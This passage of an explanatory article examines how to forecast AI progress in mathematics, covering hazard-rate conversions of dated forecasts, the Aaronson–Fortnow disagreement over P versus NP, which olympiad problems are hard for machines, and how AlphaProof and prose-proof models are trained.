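The forecast "by 2046" can be wrong only if the proof comes too late. If Gasarch had also written "10% by 2036", readers could have seen that the proof arrived surprisingly early. A run of such surprises would show that a forecaster's dates were too late, but a single one is weak evidence, because one event in ten should happen before its 10% date.

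Three dates can express thin evidence if they are far enough apart. Someone who knows little about a problem can put the 10% date next year and the 90% date in 2100. Kent's colleagues would still object to the bogus precision. Their worry is reasonable when the evidence is thin, and Kent himself wanted to keep the bare word "possible" for cases in which nobody could estimate the odds. But the audience learns far more from widely spaced dates than from "possible", and the dates can still turn out to be wrong.

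### Converting a date into a yearly probability

Budgets, prediction markets and yearly contests need a probability for each year. Forecasters get this from the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given period if it has not already happened.

Take a speaker who gives an even chance within three years, and assume for now that the hazard rate, h, is the same every year. The chance that nothing happens in the first year is 1 − h. For nothing to happen in three years, this has to occur three times in a row, so the chance is (1 − h)³. The speaker says that this equals one half:

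(1 − h)³ = 0.5

1 − h = 0.794

h = 0.206, or about 21% a year

If the probability of an event within n years is P, and its chance is the same each year until it happens, that yearly chance is h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For a 50% probability within three years, h is about 20.6%. Dividing 50% by three gives 16.7% a year, which amounts to only a 42% chance over the three years. The yearly chances can't be added because each applies only if the event hasn't already happened.

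The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is usually false. A constant rate suits events such as radioactive decay, where the past makes no difference, but it fits a yearly contest badly. Spread evenly over the year, a 21% annual chance is 1.9% a month, but official olympiad scores come only in July, so the whole 21% belongs to that month. Moving a deadline from June 30 to July 31 therefore adds a full year's chance, while moving it from July 31 to the following June 30 adds none.

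A constant rate also leaves out progress. When systems improve quickly, the yearly chance of a solution should start small and grow. After Google DeepMind's near miss in 2024, it would have been strange to give the 2025 contest the same probability as the 2024 one. The rate can also fall. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods are good enough for some problem. If they are, the yearly chance of a solution is 60%, and if they are not, it is 2%. The chance for the first year is the average of the two, 31%. If that year passes without a solution, the probability that the methods are good enough drops from 50% to 29%, and the chance of a solution in the second year drops to 19%.

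All three patterns in the table give an even chance within three years. The yearly figures are the chances if nothing has happened before.

| Hazard rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21% | 21% | 21% | 50% |
| Rising, as systems improve | 5% | 20% | 34% | 50% |
| Falling, as failures show that the problem is hard | 31% | 19% | 10% | 50% |

Someone deciding this month whether to redesign an exam needs the probability for the first year. "Fifty percent within three years" doesn't give that probability, which differs sixfold between the last two rows of the table.

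The speaker's three dates help to choose the pattern. With a constant rate and a 50% date three years away, the 10% date comes after five and a half months and the 90% date after ten years. Few people have such a lopsided spread in mind. Someone who answers "one, three and five years" has described a rate that rises steeply, from 10% in the first year to about 25% in each of the next two and about 55% in each of the last two. These rates are worth reading back to the speaker, who may want to change the dates.

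### What some well-known remarks lacked

The following examples come from articles and comments on the news, not from forecasting contests. A few more words in each would have made it possible to score as a forecast.

In January 2024 Manon Bischoff, an editor at the German-language version of Scientific American, wrote about the first version of AlphaGeometry. *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) reports that she thought AI models were still "a few years" from when they "could conceivably compete" at the IMO. Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score six months after her article, and two models reached gold after eighteen months. Her estimate looks too long, but "compete" could mean anything from attempting the paper to winning, and "conceivably" weakens the claim further. To make the forecast testable, she needed only to name a score,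 such as 29 points under exam conditions, and the date by which she saw a 50% chance of a model reaching it. If that date had been July 2027, a gold medal in July 2025 would have been early but not shocking, and a second date, for a 10% chance, would have shown how early it was.

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, seemed more specific. After the gold-medal scores of July 2025, Reuters reported his view that mathematicians would be using AI to solve open research problems in less than a year, which sets a deadline of July 2026 (*Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, South China Morning Post). By June 10, 2026, an AI had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, a result Fortnow called impressive in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity,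 2026).

Jung was therefore right, at least on a natural reading, though a strict judge might ask whether a model that a company runs on its own counts as one "used by mathematicians". The remark also included no probability, and "less than a year" is the reporter's paraphrase. In the sentence Reuters quoted directly, Jung said only that the new models "will enable the potential for collaboration", and gave no date. Anyone scoring forecasts should check the speaker's own words first.

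Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more cautious that month. In a statement Willison quoted, Litt called olympiad gold "immensely impressive", then asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." Litt explained that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but added that some or all of them might be solved soon or might already have been.

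The proof came sixteen months later, but it does not refute Litt's claim, which was about the evidence available in July 2025. A gold medal was weak evidence about a problem of that kind. To make a forecast, Litt would have had to give a probability for an AI proof by a certain date, such as the end of 2026. The published words are compatible with a figure of 1%, which would look bad today, or 15%, which would look rather good.

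A bet Aaronson had already made shows how simple a dated forecast can be. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, bet $100 that no AI would earn a gold medal at the IMO by December 4, 2026. Aaronson took the other side and reported winning in 2025. The event, the deadline and the two judges fit in one sentence. The IMO gives medals only to students, but the two friends evidently agreed on what a gold medal would mean for an AI. The bet doesn't show how confident each of them was. At equal stakes, it would show only that Aaronson put the chance above 50% and Davis put it below. The bet would have been the same whether Davis said 10% and Aaronson 90%, or Davis said 45% and Aaronson 55%.

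### A live disagreement about P and NP

Aaronson and Fortnow now disagree about a harder problem, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying all the groups. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP cannot be solved efficiently, but nobody has proved it.

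On November 25, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof "is not far". Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow repeated his long-held belief: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

If "not far" allows for forty years, both statements could be true, because a proof might come after Fortnow's death. A proof next week would confirm Aaronson's statement and refute Fortnow's. But Aaronson's has no deadline, so the lack of a proof can never refute it, and Fortnow's can't be confirmed while he is alive. "My lifetime" is also a strange unit when research is speeding up. A reader of Fortnow's post objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical work in months, so Fortnow was in effect claiming that people would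 not have found a proof in centuries.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) gives a 96% probability that P ≠ NP is true but doesn't forecast when it might be proved, listing "Tomorrow? Next week? Next month? In a year?" and declining to choose. The estimate was 97% until AI systems refuted a related conjecture in October. It then fell to 95% and rose a point after the November results. Someone who holds the 96% estimate cannot consistently give a higher probability that a proof will ever appear, because a false statement cannot be correctly proved.

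The two agree that P ≠ NP but disagree about what the recent results mean. In the last week of November, AI systems proved several lower bounds, theorems that no method can solve a given problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. One showed that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Another determined the minimum number of steps needed to multiply large matrices, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

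But these theorems are about algebraic circuits, which can only do arithmetic such as adding and multiplying, while ordinary computers can also manipulate individual bits. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on November 24 that algebraic circuits could be much weaker, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP gives no way to handle the full power of computation. In Fortnow's view, a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, however strange, and nobody has a good approach to that.

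A commenter on Fortnow's June post pointed out that this argument proves too much, because Alan Turing gave a short proof in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Another reader replied that ruling out all algorithms is much easier than ruling out only the fast ones. Neither comment addresses Fortnow's observation about the lack of an approach, which seems the stronger part of the case.

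Both could answer the following three questions with probabilities. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Question | Deadline | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Will someone publish a correct proof that P ≠ NP? | End of 2027, 2035 and 2050 | "Not far" and "in my lifetime", with calendar dates in their place |
| Will someone prove that no algorithm solves SAT in quadratic time? | End of 2027 | Whether anyone can prove even a modest limit on general algorithms |
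| Will someone prove the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP? | End of 2027 | Whether the November results carry over from arithmetic to bits |

SAT is the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and quadratic time means that doubling the formula's length roughly quadruples the work. Fortnow proposed this question in Computational Complexity in June as one that should be "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP, and told readers they would fail at it too. The clairvoyant would ask what kind of computer is meant, because it is much easier to prove that a problem needs at least quadratic time on a machine that must move back and forth along a single tape. The criteria should specify a machine with random-access memory.

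The Boolean counterpart, also from Fortnow, is that no small, shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can count the solutions to every NP problem. "Small" means that the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input size n, and "shallow" means that the depth grows no faster than (log n)². Fortnow described this as weaker than the usual goal for such circuits but still a major result. It bears directly on the disagreement, since Aaronson is encouraged by the algebraic theorems and Fortnow doubts that they transfer to Boolean circuits.

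Each forecaster's probabilities must be consistent. A proof of P ≠ NP would also prove that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm, so a proof of the SAT result by a given date must be at least as probable as a proof of P ≠ NP by that date.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for P versus NP would be a poor test of whether a forecast has come true, because years could pass between a correct proof and the award. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the institute's president said that the prize rules predate AI and that a decision on the Riemann hypothesis was pending.

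A Lean proof would be faster to check, and Aaronson noted in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with one. Somebody would still have to write the formal statement of P ≠ NP in advance and get both men to accept it, which is real work. In June, Fortnow could not get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Two or three complexity theorists could then confirm that a submitted file proves the agreed statement, and the date of publication would count as the date of the event.

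It would also help to know what would change their minds. Fortnow writes that these beliefs "have not wavered even in this AI age", so he could say in advance whether a proof of the Boolean counterpart would move the 50% date, and by how much. Aaronson should say how a year without progress would affect his forecast. P ≠ NP was missing from the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson put it. If all three answers are no at the end of 2027, he will have to either push back the date for "not far" or lower its probability, and he can decide now which he would do.

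## Judging which problems are hard for a machine

To forecast when a machine will solve a task, a forecaster has to judge how hard the task is for the machine, and human scores can mislead. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes two extremes from the 2025 Putnam. Nearly all of the company's mathematicians failed to solve one problem, about powers of 2 dividing the terms of a fast-growing sequence, but AxiomProver found a proof in five hours. Another problem depended on an inequality that is obvious from a graph, yet according to Axiom Math it took 556 lines of Lean.

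A problem tends to be easy for a machine if somebody knows a routine that turns it into calculation. Whether such a routine exists depends largely on the type of problem.

### Geometry turns into algebra

Coordinates turn plane geometry problems into algebra, which makes them easier to automate than they look when students solve them by drawing a figure and trying to notice something. For example, to prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, we can put the ends of the diameter at A = (−1, 0) and B = (1, 0). Any other point P = (x, y) on the circle satisfies x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines PA and PB are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which multiplies out to the same equation.

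An olympiad figure can produce many such equations, with higher powers. In the late 1970s the mathematician Wu Wenjun found a mechanical way to handle them. A program writes each condition as a polynomial equation, rearranges the equations so that each introduces one new unknown, and divides the polynomial for the claim by each in turn. If the final remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

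AlphaGeometry works more like a student. One program derives what it can from the figure, such as equal angles, and if that doesn't solve the problem, a language model proposes an extra point. The right point can make a hard problem routine. The main step in Evan Chen's solution to problem 2 of 2026 is to add the midpoints of two segments. Seven points then turn out to lie on one circle, and the rest of the proof takes a few lines.

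General language models usually work in coordinates. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives an example from an American school contest, where the task is to rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° around the origin and find where the old and new curves meet in the lower right quadrant. The models derived the new curve's equation, combined it with the old one and solved a fourth-degree equation. A quick student sees that, because the parabola is symmetric, reflecting it in a certain line has the same effect as the rotation. The curves meet on that line, so a quadratic equation is enough. A model can do without such shortcuts, which students need because they have little time.

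### An inequality in one line

Many inequalities in three variables also yield to a routine. The square of a real number is never negative, so an inequality holds if the difference between its two sides is a sum of squares. Suppose the task is to prove that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca.

Start with the squares of the differences:

(a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b²

(b − c)² = b² − 2bc + c²

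(c − a)² = c² − 2ca + a²

Adding the three lines gives 2(a² + b² + c²) − 2(ab + bc + ca). This total is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. Halving it gives a² + b² + c² − (ab + bc + ca) ≥ 0, which is the claim. The two sides are equal only when a = b = c.

In Lean, the proof takes one line after the statement:

```
example (a b c : ℝ) : a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
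```

The word "nlinarith" calls a tactic, a small program that carries out part of a proof. The brackets contain three hints, each stating that a certain square is not negative. The tactic assumes that the inequality is false and searches for a contradiction. It multiplies everything out and treats a², b², c², ab, bc and ca as six separate unknowns, so that all the inequalities are linear. Then it looks for multiples of these inequalities that add up to something impossible. Here, adding half of each hint gives a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca ≥ 0. Combining this with the assumption that the same quantity is below zero gives 0 < 0, which completes the proof.

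Computers are very good at finding such multiples, so the hard part is choosing the hints. Without hints, the tactic would start from facts such as a² ≥ 0, which are not enough here.

### Was it reasoning or the tactic?

The same three hints are at the center of a dispute about OpenAI's 2022 prover. One of its two adapted IMO problems, from 1964, was to prove that the sides a, b and c of any triangle satisfy

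a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

The prover's whole solution was a call to nlinarith with the squares of the three differences. It works because the right side minus the left side is half the sum of these products:

(b + c − a)(b − c)², (c + a − b)(c − a)² and (a + b − c)(a − b)².

The sum of any two sides of a triangle is greater than the third, so each product is a positive number times a square. The tactic can multiply pairs of known inequalities, so it can form these products once it has the hints.

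OpenAI stressed that its model had invented the hints, and critics replied that the tactic had done most of the proving. The critics have the better case for this proof. Suppose a program without any learning tries only squares of simple expressions that add, subtract or leave out each of a, b and c. Ignoring changes of sign, there are only 13 such expressions and 286 ways to choose three of them, so the program could try them all.

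The other adapted proof is better evidence of the model's ability. It first set up the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, then proved another intermediate inequality, and only then called nlinarith with similar hints. A short list of candidates would not have contained those steps. But the planning took only a few steps, in the area where Lean's tactics were strongest. One critic wanted to see a model solve an olympiad problem in combinatorics or number theory, and AlphaProof solved one in number theory two years later.

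In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, Bailey (2022) found a typing error in the formal statement of another of OpenAI's examples, and one of the prover's developers agreed that the error had made the problem trivial.

### How large the search is

If a prover can choose among b steps at each point and the proof has n steps, there are bⁿ possible sequences. With 20 choices and 10 steps, that is about 10 trillion. Two of the Lean proofs that Axiom Math published for the 2025 Putnam are much longer, with 561 and 1,701 tactics. With only ten choices at each step, the longer one would be one sequence among 10¹⁷⁰¹.

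The number of choices isn't fixed either. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a prover can introduce a new term at any moment, such as a square to use as a hint, an extra point or a claim to prove first. The set of possible steps is infinite, as OpenAI said, because a step can be any length. A reader objected that each byte has at most 256 possible values, which is correct but doesn't limit the number of bytes. The nlinarith line above has 67 characters, and with 100 possible characters there are 10¹³⁴ strings of that length.

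A learned model makes the search smaller by trying likely steps first. If it picks a useful step with probability p each time, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ and needs about 1/pⁿ attempts on average. For a 10-step proof and p = 0.5, that is about 1,000 attempts instead of 10 trillion.

| Length of proof | Chance of a useful step | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 50% | about 1,000 |
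| 561 steps | 90% | about 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 561 steps | 99% | about 280 |

A modest improvement in the model can therefore make a hopeless problem easy. This may partly explain why abilities in this field have arrived so suddenly.

The table is calculated as if the prover started again after every mistake, each point had the same odds, and only one route led to a proof. Real provers do better. In Bailey's thread, Jason Rute said that OpenAI's model proposed tactics, tried them in Lean and chose which branch of the search to continue. Such a search loses little time on steps that Lean rejects, but much more on legal steps that lead nowhere.

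Splitting a proof into parts helps even more. AxiomProver's 1,701 tactics are divided among 78 theorems, or about 22 each. If p is 90%, a 22-step proof takes about ten attempts, so all 78 would take about 800 attempts. A single chain of 1,701 steps would take about 10⁷⁸ attempts. But the prover first has to find 78 useful intermediate claims in an unlimited set.

### Equations with an obvious first move

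Some problems that look open-ended have a first move that most trained contestants would try. A functional equation asks which functions satisfy a relation for all values of the variables, and the usual start is to substitute convenient values. Problem 5 of 2026, which uses inequalities instead of an equation, asks for all functions f on the positive real numbers with

√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y)).

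Setting x = f(t) and y = t makes the left and right expressions both equal f(t), so the middle one must equal f(t) too. This gives f(f(t)) = 2f(t) − t, so t, f(t), f(f(t)) and so on increase in equal steps. The rest of Evan Chen's solution shows that the step size doesn't depend on t, so f adds the same constant to every number.

A similar routine sometimes works for Diophantine equations, whose solutions must be whole numbers. For example, x² + y² = 2027 has no solution. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of two squares cannot leave remainder 3, as 2027 does. A program can try this test with one divisor after another. Such tests do not settle many Diophantine equations, so a forecaster has to look at the particular problem and not only at its type.

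### What AlphaProof solved in 2024

Problem 6 of 2024 was also a functional equation, but only five students solved it. For each pair of numbers, one of two relations held, and solvers weren't told which. AlphaProof solved it too, and its solution became the main evidence that a machine could solve a very hard olympiad problem.

Greg Burnham examined that solution for Epoch AI before the 2025 contest and was disappointed. People solve the problem by proving general properties of the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice, and then building on them. AlphaProof instead applied the given relation repeatedly, which produced a long case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organizers' marking guide resembles AlphaProof's. Burnham suspected that such repetitive casework would not work for most interesting mathematics.

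The proof's style didn't affect the score, because Lean had checked the proof, but it did matter for predicting what AlphaProof would solve next. AlphaProof could apply the relation in problem 6 repeatedly. It failed the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5, which had no similar relation and required contestants to understand an unfamiliar situation.

In Problem 5, a snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column hides more than one. The snail returns to the start whenever it meets a monster, but it remembers where the monster was. Three is the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, although trying one column after another could take 2,023.

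On the first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. The rest of that monster's column must then be safe. If the monster isn't at the edge of the board, the snail can go around it on the left or right and enter the column from the side. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of the two ways is blocked, and two more attempts are enough. A monster at the edge needs a slightly longer argument.

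This solution requires almost no mathematical knowledge, but the idea is hard to find. The problem was also awkward to express in Lean, because a strategy has to specify what the snail does after every possible discovery. Google DeepMind's team needed more than a day just to write the problem statement.

AlphaProof also solved problem 2 on the 2024 paper, a number theory problem. Burnham found its solution reasonably human-like. The main idea was to look at remainders after division by ab + 1, where a and b are the numbers in the problem. When Burnham gave that idea to o4-mini-high, a small public language model, it wrote a valid proof. The smaller model lacked only that idea, so the gap between the two systems on this problem was much smaller than you would expect from their scores.

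Combinatorics isn't always hard for machines. Axiom's engineers were surprised when AxiomProver solved a Putnam problem about a game. Alice and Bob start with a string of zeros and take turns changing one digit by 1. The digits must stay between 0 and 2, no string may appear twice, and a player who cannot move loses. Bob always wins if, after each of Alice's moves, he switches the first nonzero digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. This pairs up every string except all zeros, so whenever Alice reaches a new string, Bob can still move to its partner. The proof took 1,701 tactics, but the strategy can be stated in one sentence and doesn't depend on earlier moves.

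### The 2025 paper, problem by problem

*Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Evan Chen, 2025) rates the difficulty of recent problems in steps of 5, usually from 0 to 50. The ratings measure difficulty for people, and Chen, who coaches the US team, warns that they are subjective. After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI compared the ratings with the solutions from the two language models that scored gold.

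| Problem | Rating | Area | For people | For the gold-medal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Easy after one insight | Solved with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A long grind | Solved by grinding |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | The obvious approach works | Solved much as people do |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Straightforward, with several cases | Solved much as people do |
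| 5 | 15 | Algebra | The obvious approach works | Solved much as people do |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Long, and needs creativity and abstraction | No correct answer |

Problem 1 was the easiest for people but hard for machines. Contestants had to cover a triangle of points with a given number of lines. A person looking at the figure can see that, in all but the smallest cases, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line and the points on it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The gold-medal models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step, and none of the public models MathArena tested solved the problem. Yet one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3, which has a rating of 25.

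A forecaster could use human difficulty ratings to tell an easy contest from a hard one, but they were much less reliable for ordering the six problems on an IMO paper. Epoch AI put problems from several school contests on a ten-point scale. Public models in 2025 solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or below, and GPT-5 solved 69% of those rated 6. No language model in the data had solved a problem rated 9, the level of the hardest IMO problems.

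Which problems are hard also depends on the type of machine. Epoch AI gave the public version of Deep Think ten attempts at each of problems 5 and 6 from 2024, and every attempt failed. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 a year earlier but failed problem 5, the snail problem, even though Evan Chen had rated problem 6 harder, at 40 compared with 35.

### Why every leading system missed problem 6

Problem 6 of 2025 is easy to state. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column of a 2,025 by 2,025 grid.

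The natural idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill the space on either side with strips, which takes 4,048 tiles. For grids up to three by three, nothing beats the diagonal. The first improvement comes at four by four, where the diagonal needs six tiles and this arrangement needs five. Each letter is a tile, and the dots are uncovered squares:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Larger versions of this pattern do much better than the diagonal. Since 2,025 is 45 × 45, the best total is 2,025 + 45 + 45 − 3 = 2,112 tiles. A solver then has to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. One way starts with the longest rising and longest falling sequences of uncovered squares, read from left to right. The product of their lengths is at least 2,025 by a classical theorem, so the sum of their lengths is at least 90. The solver still has to show that the number of tiles is at least 2,025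 plus that sum, minus 3.

Epoch AI described the difficulty of hard olympiad problems in terms of abstraction, creativity and depth (the number of steps), and found that this problem needed a lot of all three. The models failed at the start. MathArena's marking scheme gave a point for an arrangement that reached the right total, 2,112, and no AI system earned any credit, so Epoch AI inferred that none had found that number. OpenAI's model produced no solution, according to the company's announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. One of the company's researchers said the model at least knew it didn't have the right answer.

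Nobody has shown exactly why all the models failed, but the problem combined several features that models are known to handle badly. Small cases suggest the wrong pattern, the better one is easiest to see as a picture, and no standard theorem points to it. The models had got through problem 1 with algebra, but there they only had to justify a simple step, whereas problem 6 required them to discover the arrangement first.

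### Whether the gap had closed by 2026

The third problem of 2026 has similar requirements. Liu Bang and Xiang Yu share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more, and they cut the stick at every mark. They take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. The task is to find the greatest total length Liu can guarantee himself.

If each may mark one point, Liu should mark the stick one third of the way along. Xiang's best reply is to halve the longer part, which leaves three equal pieces, and Liu gets two of them. If each may mark n points, Liu should divide the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ, which guarantees Liu 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of the stick.

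Evan Chen's proof that Liu cannot do better starts by counting the sets that Liu's n + 1 parts can form. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ of them, including the empty set, and each has a total length between 0 and 1, so two of the totals must differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang removes any part those two sets share, lines up what remains of them, and makes matching cuts so that nearly all the pieces come in equal pairs. A separate argument shows that Liu's division works against every reply. Many people proposed a strategy for Xiang based on repeatedly cutting the longest pieces, but Chen notes that it fails.

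Problem 6 has no answer to guess. The sequence starts from any whole number above 1, and each new term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. Contestants must prove that the gaps between terms repeat from the start. From 15, the sequence runs 15, 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45, and it goes up by 30 every eight terms. The main step is to show that large prime factors don't matter. Some coordinators tried to prove a purely combinatorial version that doesn't use the order of the numbers, but Chen notes that it is false.

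Problems 3 and 6 were hard for people. The American team placed second, with two of its six students getting full marks on problem 3 and four on problem 6, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). The British Mathematical Olympiad lists one full solution to each problem from its six students. A mid-table team earned one point out of a possible 42 on each.

The leading AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and AxiomProver, solved both. The best systems had therefore closed the gap in hard combinatorics, at least for problems like the stick game. The comparison with 2025 isn't exact, because Chen's notes give no difficulty ratings for 2026. The stick game may also have been easier to start, since its small cases point to the right pattern: 2/3, 4/7, 8/15.

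Weaker models still had trouble with these problems. The next table compares the median contestant with the average of the eight models Cline tested, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Problem in 2026 | Type | Median contestant | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number theory | 7 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Geometry | 1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Combinatorial game | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Game with triangles | 7 | 6.4 |
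| 5 | Functional inequality | 2 | 6.5 |
| 6 | Number theory | 0 | 3.4 |

Cline's scores are the best of several attempts, so the columns are better for comparing the order of the problems than the size of the scores. The order is much the same except for problem 5, which opens with an obvious substitution. Most students got little credit for it, while seven of the eight models solved it completely. Geometry was harder for the models than its reputation suggests. None had a specialized geometry program, and only two of the eight solved problem 2. A forecaster judging a general language model in 2026 could start from human scores, then raise the estimate for problems with a standard first move. For a specialized prover, starting from the routines it has would be safer.

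## Judging which methods could succeed

How hard a problem is depends on the kind of machine that attempts it, so a forecaster also has to ask which kinds could succeed. Two routes led to medal-level olympiad scores. On the formal route, a model writes proofs in Lean and learns from those that Lean accepts. On the natural-language route, a general reasoning model learns to write proofs in prose and gets hours of computation for the exam. The natural-language route reached gold first, in July 2025, although the IMO Grand Challenge was based on the assumption that the formal route would.

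### Learning from the proofs that Lean accepts

OpenAI's 2022 prover improved through expert iteration. This training loop starts with a language model that has already learned from human-written Lean proofs.

1. The model proposes tactics for each problem in a large collection, and a search program tries them in Lean.
2. Lean rejects every invalid step, so any proof that reaches the end is correct.
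3. The program adds the successful proofs to the training data.
4. The developers retrain the model on the larger set and repeat the process.

Nobody has to supply solutions, because Lean checks the model's proofs. Each round of training can also enable the model to solve harder problems. If a round raises the chance that each step is useful from 50% to 70%, a ten-step proof takes about 35 attempts on average instead of about 1,000. But the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so developers need problems just beyond its current ability.

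OpenAI's prover solved 36.6% of the test problems in miniF2F, according to a comparison by Hubert and colleagues. AlphaProof later solved 96.3% of a corrected version, using an average of two minutes per problem on one TPU, a Google AI chip.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof's developers treated proving as a one-player game. The position is the current state of the proof in Lean. Each move applies a tactic and subtracts one point from the score, so the shortest proof scores best. When a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part takes three more tactics and the other takes five, the player loses five points, not eight. The player therefore does best by splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

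A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A search program uses these suggestions to build a tree of possible proofs. At each position it follows the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)

Q is larger the closer the tactic seems to bring the proof to completion. P reflects how strongly the network favors the tactic, N is the number of tries from this position, n is the number of those tries that used this tactic, and c sets how much the program explores. After 100 tries, an untested tactic with P = 0.2 gets a bonus of 2c. If 19 of those tries had used that tactic, its bonus would be only 0.1c. Shrinking the bonus this way keeps the search from spending all its time on the first promising idea.

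A chess program can always start from the same position, but a prover needs many different problems. People had translated far too few into Lean, so Google DeepMind's team had experts translate about 2,500 and used these to train a version of Gemini as a translator. It turned roughly a million natural-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements, often several versions of the same problem. In a test on 50 IMO problems, its first translation was correct for 60% of them, but for only 33% of those in combinatorics.

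The mistakes did little harm, because a wrong translation was still a statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. It tried both, and spent most of its effort on new problems and those it solved only some of the time. As in expert iteration, only the successes went into the training data. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days. The main training took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

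### Training on variations of the contest problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on the problem itself. Gemini wrote variations of it, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate claims. The most promising variations then served as starting points for more, until there were hundreds of thousands of valid Lean statements. For the 1964 problem about 2ⁿ − 1 and 7, useful variations might replace 7 with 31, or require only a proof that every multiple of 3 works. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the original problem and its variations until it found a proof. This took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved at the 2024 IMO.

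Hubert and colleagues measured what the extra computation gained on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry.

| Average computation per problem | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variations | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variations | 58.3% |

The last tenfold increase in computation added only about 11 solved problems. The best version solved about three quarters of the problems in number theory and algebra but only 20% of those in combinatorics. These figures suggest that, after the 2024 contest, gaining one more point required a better method rather than just more computation, at least in years when combinatorics made up a third of the contest.

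### Training a model to write proofs in prose

The main difficulty with the natural-language route is deciding what to reward. The simplest method uses problems with known answers. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. But a solution can reach the right answer with a gap in the argument, and some olympiad problems have no final answer to check.

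*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a way around this problem. The first stage of training rewards correct answers. In the second, another language model, DeepSeekMath-V2, judges whether each whole proof is valid, rigorous and complete. When a proof fails, the model being trained has to find the gaps and write a corrected version. Rare successes stay in the training data long enough for the model to learn from them. During a test, the system goes through the same cycle of writing, checking and correcting proofs.

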